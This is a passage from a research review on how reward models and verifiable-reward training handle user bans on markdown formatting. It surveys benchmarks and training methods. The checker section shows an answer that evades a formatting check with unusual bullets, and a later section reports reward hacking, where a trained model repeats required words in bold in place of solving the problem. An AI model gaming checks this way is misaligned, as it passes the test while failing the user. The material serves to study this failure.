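Later studies still treat a preference for formatting as a bias to correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models may favour lists even when prose suits the question better, perhaps because raters' preferred answers contained more lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the double asterisks in an answer to correct for a preference for bold. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard reward model preferred bold 89.0% of the time and lists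 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues had already published the same two figures for their own standard model, so this is probably not an independent result.

Raters may not be the only source of the bias. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing chat or base model, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by the model they were built from. This held for each set of preference data used in the study. A reward model built from a chat model that often writes lists might therefore favour lists before it is trained on any votes, although the study didn't test formatting separately.

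### Answers that look better but disobey

Pairs where one answer obeys the instruction and the other looks better show the sign of $b - c$. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a benchmark that includes such pairs. In one pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The answer that follows the instruction is just "96", while the other explains the general formula but never gives the number.

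Two reward models and a similar preference model chose the answer that followed the instruction over one that looked better in only 31–38% of 319 pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two human experts agreed on 57 of the 60 pairs they checked, so the right answer was usually clear to a person who was looking for it.

That overstates the problem in ordinary use, because Zeng and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that had confused ChatGPT. On 100 more typical pairs, the same three models were right 63.5–70% of the time. Reward models have also improved. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave the difficult pairs to three newer reward models, which chose correctly 72–88% of the time.

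Most of LLMBar's bad answers respond to a slightly different question, which is a much cruder failure than using the wrong layout. A bulleted answer about which compost to buy can be correct, complete and helpful, and still break an instruction not to use lists. A reward model that can detect an answer to the wrong question may still fail to detect the bullets, or may not penalise them.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that deals most directly with markdown, but it tests whether reward models prefer correct answers rather than whether they prefer answers that follow instructions. It has a right and a wrong answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, state-of-the-art reward models chose the right one only 46.6% of the time. Two of the three style comparisons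 behind that figure also changed the length, so the result can't be attributed to markdown alone.

Liu and colleagues also report scores for one example, about Schrödinger's cat. A short correct answer got 4.48, and the same answer with one crucial word wrong got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra length raised it by 0.19. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on these scores would multiply the odds of the longer wrong answer, relative to the correct one, by about six. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows how a reward model can lower the score far too little for an error.

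### Reward models often miss broken rules

Two newer benchmarks test whether reward models detect broken rules when the answers are otherwise similar. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues added a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 real user requests. The reward model then had to pick the one answer out of four that followed the rule. All four came from the same chat model, which kept their general quality about equal.

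In 66.3% of cases, the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave its highest score to the answer that followed a simple rule. Most of the other models listed scored about 35–55%, and guessing would give 25%. The Skywork model did much better on a test of whether answers stay on topic, scoring 98.4%.

There is no sign that making a reward model larger is enough to solve this problem. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Llama on the same preference data. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.9%, though with only 160 questions the difference could be chance.

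Wen and colleagues used a broader set of instructions, including system prompts and conversations with several turns. They collected about eight answers to each of 842 instructions, and people or checking programs marked which constraints each answer met. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. They then tested whether the reward models ranked the answers in the right order.

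Wen and colleagues scored the orderings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 for guessing and −1 if every pair is reversed. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The table compares three dedicated reward models with two general chat models acting as judges, using Wen and colleagues' own runs of all three benchmarks.

| Judge | LLMBar, difficult pairs | RewardBench 2, precise rules | IF-RewardBench, $\tau$ |
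|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 64.4% | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.5% | 38.8% | 0.124 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.8% | 34.4% | 0.040 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 0.456 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 0.513 |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0 |

Skywork's $\tau$ of 0.133 means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for Gemini 3 Flash. No dedicated reward model did better than Skywork. A developer who uses a strong chat model as the judge would therefore give the assistant a much clearer signal about whether it followed the instruction.

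All the judges in the table did better than guessing, so on average they penalise a broken rule. But the penalty, $c$, seems to be small or unreliable in the dedicated reward models. Both benchmarks also remove most of the conflict between style and following the instruction. Wen and colleagues dropped pairs in which the disobedient answer had the better style or writing, and Malik and colleagues explained that it isn't clear whether a poor answer that follows a rule is better than a good one that breaks it. The scores are therefore evidence only about $c$. If a positive $b$ also favoured the disobedient answer, the same reward models would probably do worse.

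A judge that scores poorly on these tests doesn't necessarily produce an assistant that ignores instructions. Wen and colleagues had each judge pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new requests. Skywork's choices met 81.7% of the constraints and GPT-5-mini's met 85.7%, a much smaller gap than one might expect from their $\tau$ values.

Malik and colleagues trained chat models with reward models whose overall benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. When the reward model came from the same family as the chat model and was trained on similar prompts, the chat models scored within about a point of one another on a set of standard tests. They were clearly worse only when the reward model was very poor. Because training averages over many answers, a reward model's weak but consistent preference for obedience may be enough to teach a chat model to follow the instruction.

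### When the developer and the user disagree

Developers usually ban formatting in the system prompt, and the reward models did worst on the system-prompt part of Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Skywork's $\tau$ was 0.039 on that part, compared with 0.153 on single messages without a system prompt.

The cause seems to be conflicts between instructions, not the system prompt. Of the 247 instructions in that part, 50 came from an earlier benchmark full of such conflicts. In one example, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, while the user asks for five marked with hyphens. Wen and colleagues count the answer with three bullet points as correct because the developer's instruction has priority.

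On those 50 instructions, Skywork's $\tau$ was −0.489, so it preferred the wrong answer in about three quarters of pairs. If the overall figure is a simple average over the instructions, its $\tau$ on the other 197 was about 0.17, slightly better than on single messages. The same calculation for the 70B Llama reward model also gives 0.17.

So if a developer bans lists and the user doesn't ask for one, these reward models probably treat the ban much like any other rule. If the user does ask for a list, the models would probably reward the assistant for providing it, which is the wrong behaviour to reward in an app that can't display markdown. Many human raters would also choose the answer with the list, because the user asked for one.

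Chat models acting as judges weren't reliably better at this. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly above zero, at 0.211 and 0.161, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 scored close to −0.5. One printed verdict from Gemini 3 Flash noted that the two sets of instructions conflicted but still chose the answer that followed the user, because it would be more useful.

### No separate score for formatting bans

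None of these benchmarks reports how well reward models judge compliance with a ban on lists, headers or bold. The closest rule in RewardBench 2's published examples bans the letter u. Wen and colleagues' examples of format constraints require a particular format, such as JSON or points introduced by "First", "Second" and "Third".

A few of the pairs in Wen and colleagues' study may involve a formatting ban, because 25 of their instructions come from Inverse IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can drop habits from training when an instruction requires it. But Wen and colleagues don't score those instructions separately, and 25 would be too few for a precise result.

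Other tests have suitable answers, but their prompts don't forbid formatting. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) includes pairs in which one answer follows the prompt and the other has a deliberate format bias. The prompts come from an older collection of ordinary requests for help, so the pairs test whether a reward model is biased towards formatting, not whether it penalises formatting that the user has banned. Adding "no lists, headers or bold" to such prompts and scoring the same answers again would show how much the ban changes the reward.

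There also seems to be no published count of how people vote when a user has banned formatting and one answer ignores the ban. The Chatbot Arena figures combine all kinds of requests. Some voters choose the plainer answer even without a ban. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much markdown. Those pairs show that length and markdown don't decide every vote, but they can't show how often people prefer the shorter answer, because the test leaves out votes for the longer one.

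### Why a liking for lists may not survive a ban

The evidence for a positive $b$ comes from prompts that don't mention formatting, and $b$ may differ when the user forbids it. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it could learn that bold text is good in a study guide, neutral in a short reply and bad after a request for plain text. In that case, its preference for bold on ordinary prompts would not predict its scores when the user has banned formatting.

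*SteerRM* (2026) studies how reward models represent formatting, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. It finds one feature that responds to the double asterisks around bold text in both house adverts and staff introductions. Such features carry over from one reward model to another and appear in the early layers, which suggests that reward models detect formatting before they have processed much of the request's meaning. But a reward model has to detect bold text to penalise it, so early detection doesn't show that the bonus for formatting is automatic. *SteerRM* attributes the remaining differences between reward models to how much each one relies on these features.

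Judges also seem better at checking format than some other qualities. When Wen and colleagues gave chat models a checklist of the constraints, the models judged numerical and format constraints more accurately than ones about style or role-play. If dedicated reward models share this strength, $c$ may be higher for a formatting ban than the average results suggest.

The behaviour of trained assistants also counts against the theory that a reward for formatting always outweighs the instruction. In Freeburg's essay test, GPT-4o used plenty of markdown by default but none when markdown was banned, so it followed the instruction there, whatever its training rewarded. Some models don't fit the theory even without a ban. The tuned Llama formatted less than its base version, and GPT-5 tends to return to plain text.

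Developers can also reduce $b$ directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two separate scores, one for quality and one to capture the effect of formatting. The preference for bold fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, and in another run the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a filtered version of a standard benchmark. Deleting the training pairs that contained bold or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

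If $b$ is close to zero, even a small $c$ makes $b - c$ negative, so a reward model that penalises disobedience only weakly would still push the assistant towards obeying. This would help most where the assistant already rarely formats under a ban, since a small $c$ would leave many violations where the starting rate is high.

Length is a useful comparison. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that reward training tends to make answers longer and that people and AI judges both favour long ones. Some benchmarks now estimate the effect of length on the judge's choices and subtract it. That correction treats a long answer the same way whether or not the user set a word limit, so it lowers $b$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. Correcting for length can also go too far, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) detected signs of this in reward models trained to have no length bias. Overcorrecting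 for lists could similarly produce assistants that avoid them even when a user asks for one.

### Whether training makes models harder to steer

Even if the rewards are right, training as a whole might leave a model with defaults that are harder to change. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks where the model must adapt to information in the prompt. In one task, the model is given a person's answers to some questions in the World Values Survey and predicts that person's other answers.

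Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, though, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models were worse at using examples mainly when the examples called for something other than their usual answer.

The losses were often small. On the survey task, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. Sorensen and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers, which was lower after tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. Some of that drop is overconfidence, since the tuned versions' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely.

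Sorensen and colleagues hypothesise that tuning creates "very strong priors" that examples can't easily override. They also suggest other possible explanations, including too much training on questions with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks. The priors they describe sound a lot like ones learned from reward, but the study compares models before and after all the stages of tuning, so the reward stage may not be responsible.

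The tasks are also quite different from obeying a ban. The model has to infer what is wanted from a description and a few examples, while a user who writes "no lists" has said it outright. Tuning makes a model good at following direct requests, so a tuned model could be worse than its base version at picking up a person's style from examples and still be far better at obeying an explicit rule about style.

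The result may matter more for a common workaround, which is to show the assistant some plain replies and hope it continues in that style. If tuning makes a model less responsive to examples, a few plain replies may do less to prevent its default formatting than they would in a base model. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test formatting, so this is only a possibility.

The loss can be avoided. Sorensen and colleagues also tuned the base models with their own method, which uses no reward model and trains on many examples of varied answers to the same task. On new tasks with free-text answers, these versions matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, beat them in 4 and did worse in 1.

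## Training on formatting rules that a program can check

A reward model scores an answer as a whole, so it can score a well-formatted answer highly even when the answer breaks a ban on formatting. A checking program tests only whether the answer follows the rule, and it gives no reward to a bulleted answer when the user banned lists. Developers now train many assistants with such programs, but the rules they use almost never resemble a ban on formatting, which leaves less reason to expect this training to fix the problem.

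### One round of training

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To apply it to formatting, a developer takes an ordinary request, such as one for the five best student laptops, and adds "Do not use lists, headers or bold." The model writes several answers, say eight. The checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

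The next step compares each answer with the average of its group. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model, uses this formula:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25. The two that passed get $A_i = 0.75$ and the six that failed get −0.25. The update then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. The developer repeats this over thousands of prompts.

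If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. So if a model always formats its laptop recommendations, this training can't teach it to stop, because the model never produces a plain answer to reward.

Developers also remove prompts that the model already handles well, to save computing time. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, they had the starting model answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompt if more than 62.5% of the answers (six or more) passed. If a model obeys a formatting ban in 90% of its replies, this filter would remove about 96% of the prompts that contain only that ban. The ban would remain mainly in prompts that also contain a harder rule. The filter makes sense for teaching new skills, but it removes prompts that could help correct occasional lapses, which a user who asks 50 questions will notice.

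### A checker and how to fool it

A simple checker for lists, headers and bold might look like this:

```
function check(reply):
    for each line in reply:
        remove spaces from the start of the line
        if line starts with 1-6 "#" and a space:   return FAIL
        if line starts with "- ", "* " or "+ ":    return FAIL
        if line starts with a number and ". ":     return FAIL
    if reply contains "**":                        return FAIL
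    return PASS
```

Here are three possible answers to the gardener who asked which compost to buy and had banned lists, headers and bold:

```
ANSWER A
The peat-free compost is the best buy. It holds water well and
costs less than the manure compost, which is richer but heavy.
```

ANSWER B
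## Best buy
- **Peat-free:** holds water well and costs less
- **With manure:** richer but heavy

ANSWER C
BEST BUY
• Peat-free: holds water well and costs less
• With manure: richer but heavy
```

Answer A passes, and Answer B fails on its first line. Answer C also passes, even though any reader would see a heading and a list, because the checker doesn't test for capitals or the "•" character.

Whether that matters depends on what the person wanted. A developer who sends answers by text message might be happy with C because it contains no stray markdown symbols, but the gardener asked for no lists and got one.

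Training can spread this trick even if the model doesn't plan it. Suppose that before training, a model under the ban writes answers like A 15% of the time, like B 80% and like C 5%. In the formula for reward training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. A and C earn the same reward, so once training has removed B, the model writes A 75% of the time and C 25%. All of its answers then pass the check, but a quarter of them still contain a list.

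The developer can add "•" and lines in capitals to the forbidden patterns, but a model could still pass by putting each item on its own line with no symbol, or by returning an empty reply. The capitals rule would also wrongly reject a one-word line such as "NASA", just as the checker above would wrongly reject a plain explanation of Python that mentions `**`, the operator for raising a number to a power.

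The usual scoring methods can also hide violations. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test with checkable rules. A checker might reject a correct closing phrase only because the model put it in bold, so IFEval has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, the checker tries eight versions of each reply, some with the asterisks removed, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This is sensible for a closing phrase, but it would miss violations of a ban on bold, because removing the asterisks also removes the bold.

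### What the training rules ask for

IFEval has 25 types of rule. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) added 29 types for training, called IFTrain, and 58 for testing, called IFBench. The table groups all 112 by whether and how their wording mentions formatting.

| Rule set | Requires markdown | Requires another layout | Forbids formatting | Neutral |
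|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 3 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| IFTrain | 2 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| IFBench | 2 | 10 | 0 | 46 |

IFEval's three markdown rules require bullet points, sections highlighted with asterisks, and paragraphs separated by a markdown divider. IFTrain's two markdown rules use the same divider, and IFBench's two require bullets. The "another layout" category includes JSON, comma-separated data and one word per line. A few rules could arguably go in either that category or "neutral", but no rule in any of the three sets bans lists, headers or bold.

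The IFBench rule labeled "no_bullets_bullets" requires at least two sentences followed by at least two bullet points, although the name sounds like a ban on bullets. Another rule replaces bullets with some other separator but still asks for a list.

The rules most similar to a formatting ban are those that ban words or punctuation. IFEval has a rule against commas, and IFTrain has one against full stops and another against exclamation marks. Like a formatting ban, these rules require the model to leave out something it would normally write. The ban on full stops also prevents the model from starting a list item with "1.", though it could use bullets instead.

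At least one more recent set is similar. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, has seven types of prohibition among its 59 rules. The examples given forbid a particular word, numbers, the first person and questions. Its examples of format rules include a bulleted list and a numbered list.

A model trained on the 54 types of rule in IFEval and IFTrain is rewarded for adding markdown on request, but never for leaving it out on request. If a developer drew five different types at random for each prompt, about 40% of the prompts would contain at least one rule that requires markdown. In most of the others, formatting wouldn't affect the reward. Any effect on the model's habits would therefore be towards more formatting, though it might be weak, because the model can learn to save markdown for prompts that require it.

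### Gains on trained and untrained rules

Training that never includes a formatting ban could still help if models learn to follow instructions in general. The best test is a set of rules that the model didn't train on.

The first attempt, by the Tülu 3 developers, had little effect. They trained on 14,973 prompts containing the same types of rules as IFEval. The smaller model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 82.4%, and its score on 52 new types of rules rose from 23.9% to 24.3%.

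Pyatkin and colleagues improved the same starting model much more when they added the IFTrain rules and put several rules in each prompt. Training on up to five or six rules at a time worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three rules and IFBench's at most two.

Other developers have since adopted this kind of training. Olmo 3 was trained on about 30,000 of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts, in a mix of 105,000 that also covered maths, coding and general chat. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon gave a larger model a separate stage of training on instructions, using an AI judge that followed a written rubric. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model passed before and after training.

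| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, original training | 81.1 → 82.4 | 25.5 → 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues' training | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Pyatkin and colleagues' training | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 75.9 → 88.2 | 28.3 → 41.6 |
| Rufus-Air, instruction stage | 90.5 → 94.5 | 63.8 → 77.8 |

The IFBench gains are good evidence that the skill carries over to rules the model wasn't trained on. Tülu's score on IFBench's format rules rose from 35.2% to 64.3%. These rules include nested brackets, bullets with sub-bullets and an emoji after every sentence. But most of them require the model to add something unusual, whereas a formatting ban requires it to leave out something it usually writes.

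Other experiments show that the learning can be narrow. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar changes to the other rules. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. If a model loses some of the skill when the limit changes from 30 sentences to 10, practice with "no commas" may not carry over fully to "no headers".

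They also removed one category of IFEval rules at a time from the training. Leaving out the format rules, such as requests for bullet points, barely changed the overall score. The starting model already met 94.2% of the format rules and had little left to learn, so this result may not show transfer from the other categories.

Training with live rewards helped less on new rules than on old ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared it with training the same model on the same prompts using fixed pairs of good and bad answers. The version trained with live rewards scored 89.7% against 79.7% on IFEval, which tests the old rules, but only 30.6% against 29.3% on IFBench, which tests new ones.

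Rufus-Air also offers some evidence that training on a general preference reward doesn't have to erase what a model has learned about explicit rules. After the instruction stage, Chang and colleagues added three stages on using tools and a final one in which a judge rewarded answers people would like. The finished model scored 95.4% on IFEval and 76.9% on IFBench, within a point of its scores straight after the instruction stage. However, neither test would show whether it had become worse at obeying a formatting ban.

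### Passing the check with a bad answer

A checker rewards an answer for following the rule even if the answer is useless. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a maths problem about a flower shop came with instructions to include certain words and highlight at least six sections with markdown. Instead of solving the problem, their trained model wrote the required words over and over in bold.

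The training often caused milder damage. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training, while its scores on maths and knowledge tests fell by only one to two points.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated this kind of training on five small models or settings. On average, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but an AI judge's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The rating fell by 1.3 points even on prompts that a model passed both before and after training, so training also made answers worse where the model already followed the rules.

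One model's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. This is worrying for formatting bans, because the easiest way to avoid lists and headers is to say very little. But the damage was worst for the hardest rules, such as those about individual words. Avoiding lists is fairly easy, so training on that rule may do less damage.

ComplexBench, a separate test, scored the same models on several aspects of following instructions. The training raised the format score in four of the five cases but lowered the scores for wording, meaning and usefulness in all five, which a developer who checked only the format score would miss.

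Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding a reward model. If $V$ is the checker's reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but IFEval reached only 86.1% and IFBench only 30%, so most of the gain on new rules disappeared.

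The formula can also give a higher reward to an answer that breaks a formatting ban than to one that obeys it, because the reward model's score still counts. Suppose a prompt contains four rules worth one point each, and one of them bans lists. A plain answer that follows all four but scores 6 with the reward model gets $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. A bulleted answer that breaks only the ban and scores 8 gets $3 + 1 = 4$. This could easily happen, since many reward models give higher scores to answers with lists.

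Olmo 3's checker avoids the problem by giving no reward unless the answer follows every rule. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that gives reward in proportion to the fraction of rules followed. Partial credit helps a model that rarely follows every rule to learn, but a model told to avoid lists, headers and bold would still get two thirds of the reward if it kept the bold.

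Yoon and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. When they raised the penalty enough to restore the quality of one model's answers, the share of prompts that model passed rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Their own solution adds a small bonus for answers that would be fairly likely from the starting model if the prompt contained the request without the rules. To stop the model from writing predictable filler, they give no reward when the answer is more likely than the starting model's normal reply. Across the five cases, this raised the pass rate from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6.

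When a user bans formatting, the bonus partly rewards the habit that the user wants to suppress, because without the ban, the likely answer to a request for five laptops is a formatted list. But the bonus is only 0.1, and with at most five rules per prompt, each rule is worth at least 0.2. An answer that follows the ban would still get a higher reward than one that breaks it and gets the bonus, unless the answer that follows the ban is so predictable that it loses its reward.

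### Judges, checklists and training on markdown

An AI judge can check things that a short program can't. It could recognize that answer C is a list and that an empty reply doesn't answer the question. One approach, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, gives the judge a checklist written for each instruction. *STAIF* (2026) describes this approach as combining the judge's scores with those from checking programs.

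A system that writes a checklist for every prompt could solve the problem of missing rules. A developer has to think of a ban on headers before writing a checker for it, but the system would include the ban whenever a user had asked for it. The training prompts would still have to contain such requests.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tests training with checklists instead of checking programs. DeepSeek R1 wrote the checklists and another model judged the answers. The training substantially improved Command R7B's IFEval score, which started at 73.9%, so hand-written rules aren't essential.

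Training may work best when it combines programs with an AI judge. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs for the rules they can check and a judge for the rest. The model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% when trained without the programs and 74.7% without the judge. On the third turn of Multi-IF, a test with instructions over three turns in several languages, it scored 54.0%. That score was 2 points lower without the programs and 8 points lower without the judge.

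The judge's advantage in ordinary use is less clear. Yoon and colleagues compared a bonus for answers that an AI judge rated highly with their likelihood bonus on two models. The judge bonus usually led to better-rated answers on IFBench, but the likelihood bonus did better on most of the other measures, including format on ComplexBench in both models.

Some training teaches models to produce markdown rather than avoid it. In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) trained four models to reorganise documents into a specified markdown layout, first by having them imitate 800 examples and then by using rewards. Scores for structure hardly changed. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.9700 to 0.9708, and the largest gain among the four models was from 0.9535 to 0.9603.

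This may have more to do with the score than with the training. Wang and colleagues measure structure by having a language model summarise both the answer and the reference document, then comparing the meaning of the summaries. A summary can easily lose the difference between a list and a paragraph. They acknowledge that the method may miss fine formatting errors, and recommend programs that check tables, lists and code blocks.

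*MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to use more markdown when the prompt doesn't mention formatting. Some weaker open models came close to GPT-4o on its measure. This may well be an improvement in a chat app, but it also strengthens the default that a later ban has to overcome. A model would need separate training to drop the markdown when someone asks.

### Near-perfect scores and remaining failures

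Models with high IFEval scores can still be unreliable at following instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reworded the prompts, added distractions and changed the details of the rules. The top model passed 92.1% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt only 71.0% of the time. For the weakest model, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%.

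Passing ten versions is harder than passing one, even for a model that handles every wording equally well. If the top model had failed each version independently 7.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten only 44% of the time. Its actual result suggests that it failed mostly on certain prompts. A user would then see some requests go wrong repeatedly while others nearly always work.

Models also do badly on ComplexIF's rules, but those are mostly puzzles, so the results tell us little about a simple ban on lists.

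The more serious gap is the lack of long conversations in training. The usual training prompt includes the rule beside the request, and the model writes one reply. This resembles the essay test, where models already obeyed a formatting ban nearly every time. With this setup, the reward never depends on whether the model still follows a rule at turn 6 that it was given at turn 1.

Pyatkin and colleagues did try training on conversations with several turns, but the conversations are short. The user makes a request, an assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that follows a new rule. This is useful practice for requests like "now say that without the bullets", but the rule is always in the latest message, so a model could do this perfectly and still go back to bullets two messages later.

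The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did after three kinds of training.

| Training prompts | IFEval rules, one turn | IFEval rules, rewrite | IFBench rules, one turn | IFBench rules, rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 89.1% | 85.2% | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Rewrites | 81.5% | 90.2% | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 86.6% | 89.5% | 54.8% | 72.9% |

Training on rewrites alone helped the model follow a rule the first time, but much less than training on single turns. Training on a mixture of the two closed most of that gap on the IFEval rules and gave the best results on the new rules. On the IFEval rules, training on one kind of prompt carried over only partly to the other, even though they are closely related, so training on single turns probably isn't enough for long conversations.

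Chang and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their instruction stage was also meant to help the model keep following instructions across turns, and the model's score on Multi-challenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 31.1% to 55.8%. It reached 65.8% by the end of the later stages. These gains show that developers can train this skill. IFEval measures little of it, since the model had already scored 90.5% on IFEval when it was passing less than a third of the Multi-challenge conversations.

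Bonás and colleagues found a similar gap between models. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on their strict standard with reasoning turned on, but when rules built up over three turns, models completed 60% to 96% of conversations correctly, depending on the model.

None of these training studies reports how often a model obeys a ban on lists, headers or bold before and after training. The closest results are the gains on IFBench's format rules and ComplexBench's format score, but both tests combine many kinds of request. RLVR could probably teach a model to obey a formatting ban, because the checker is easy to write and models already obey often enough to earn some rewards. But the published rule sets don't include the ban, and even if they did, filters that remove easy prompts would discard many examples of it.
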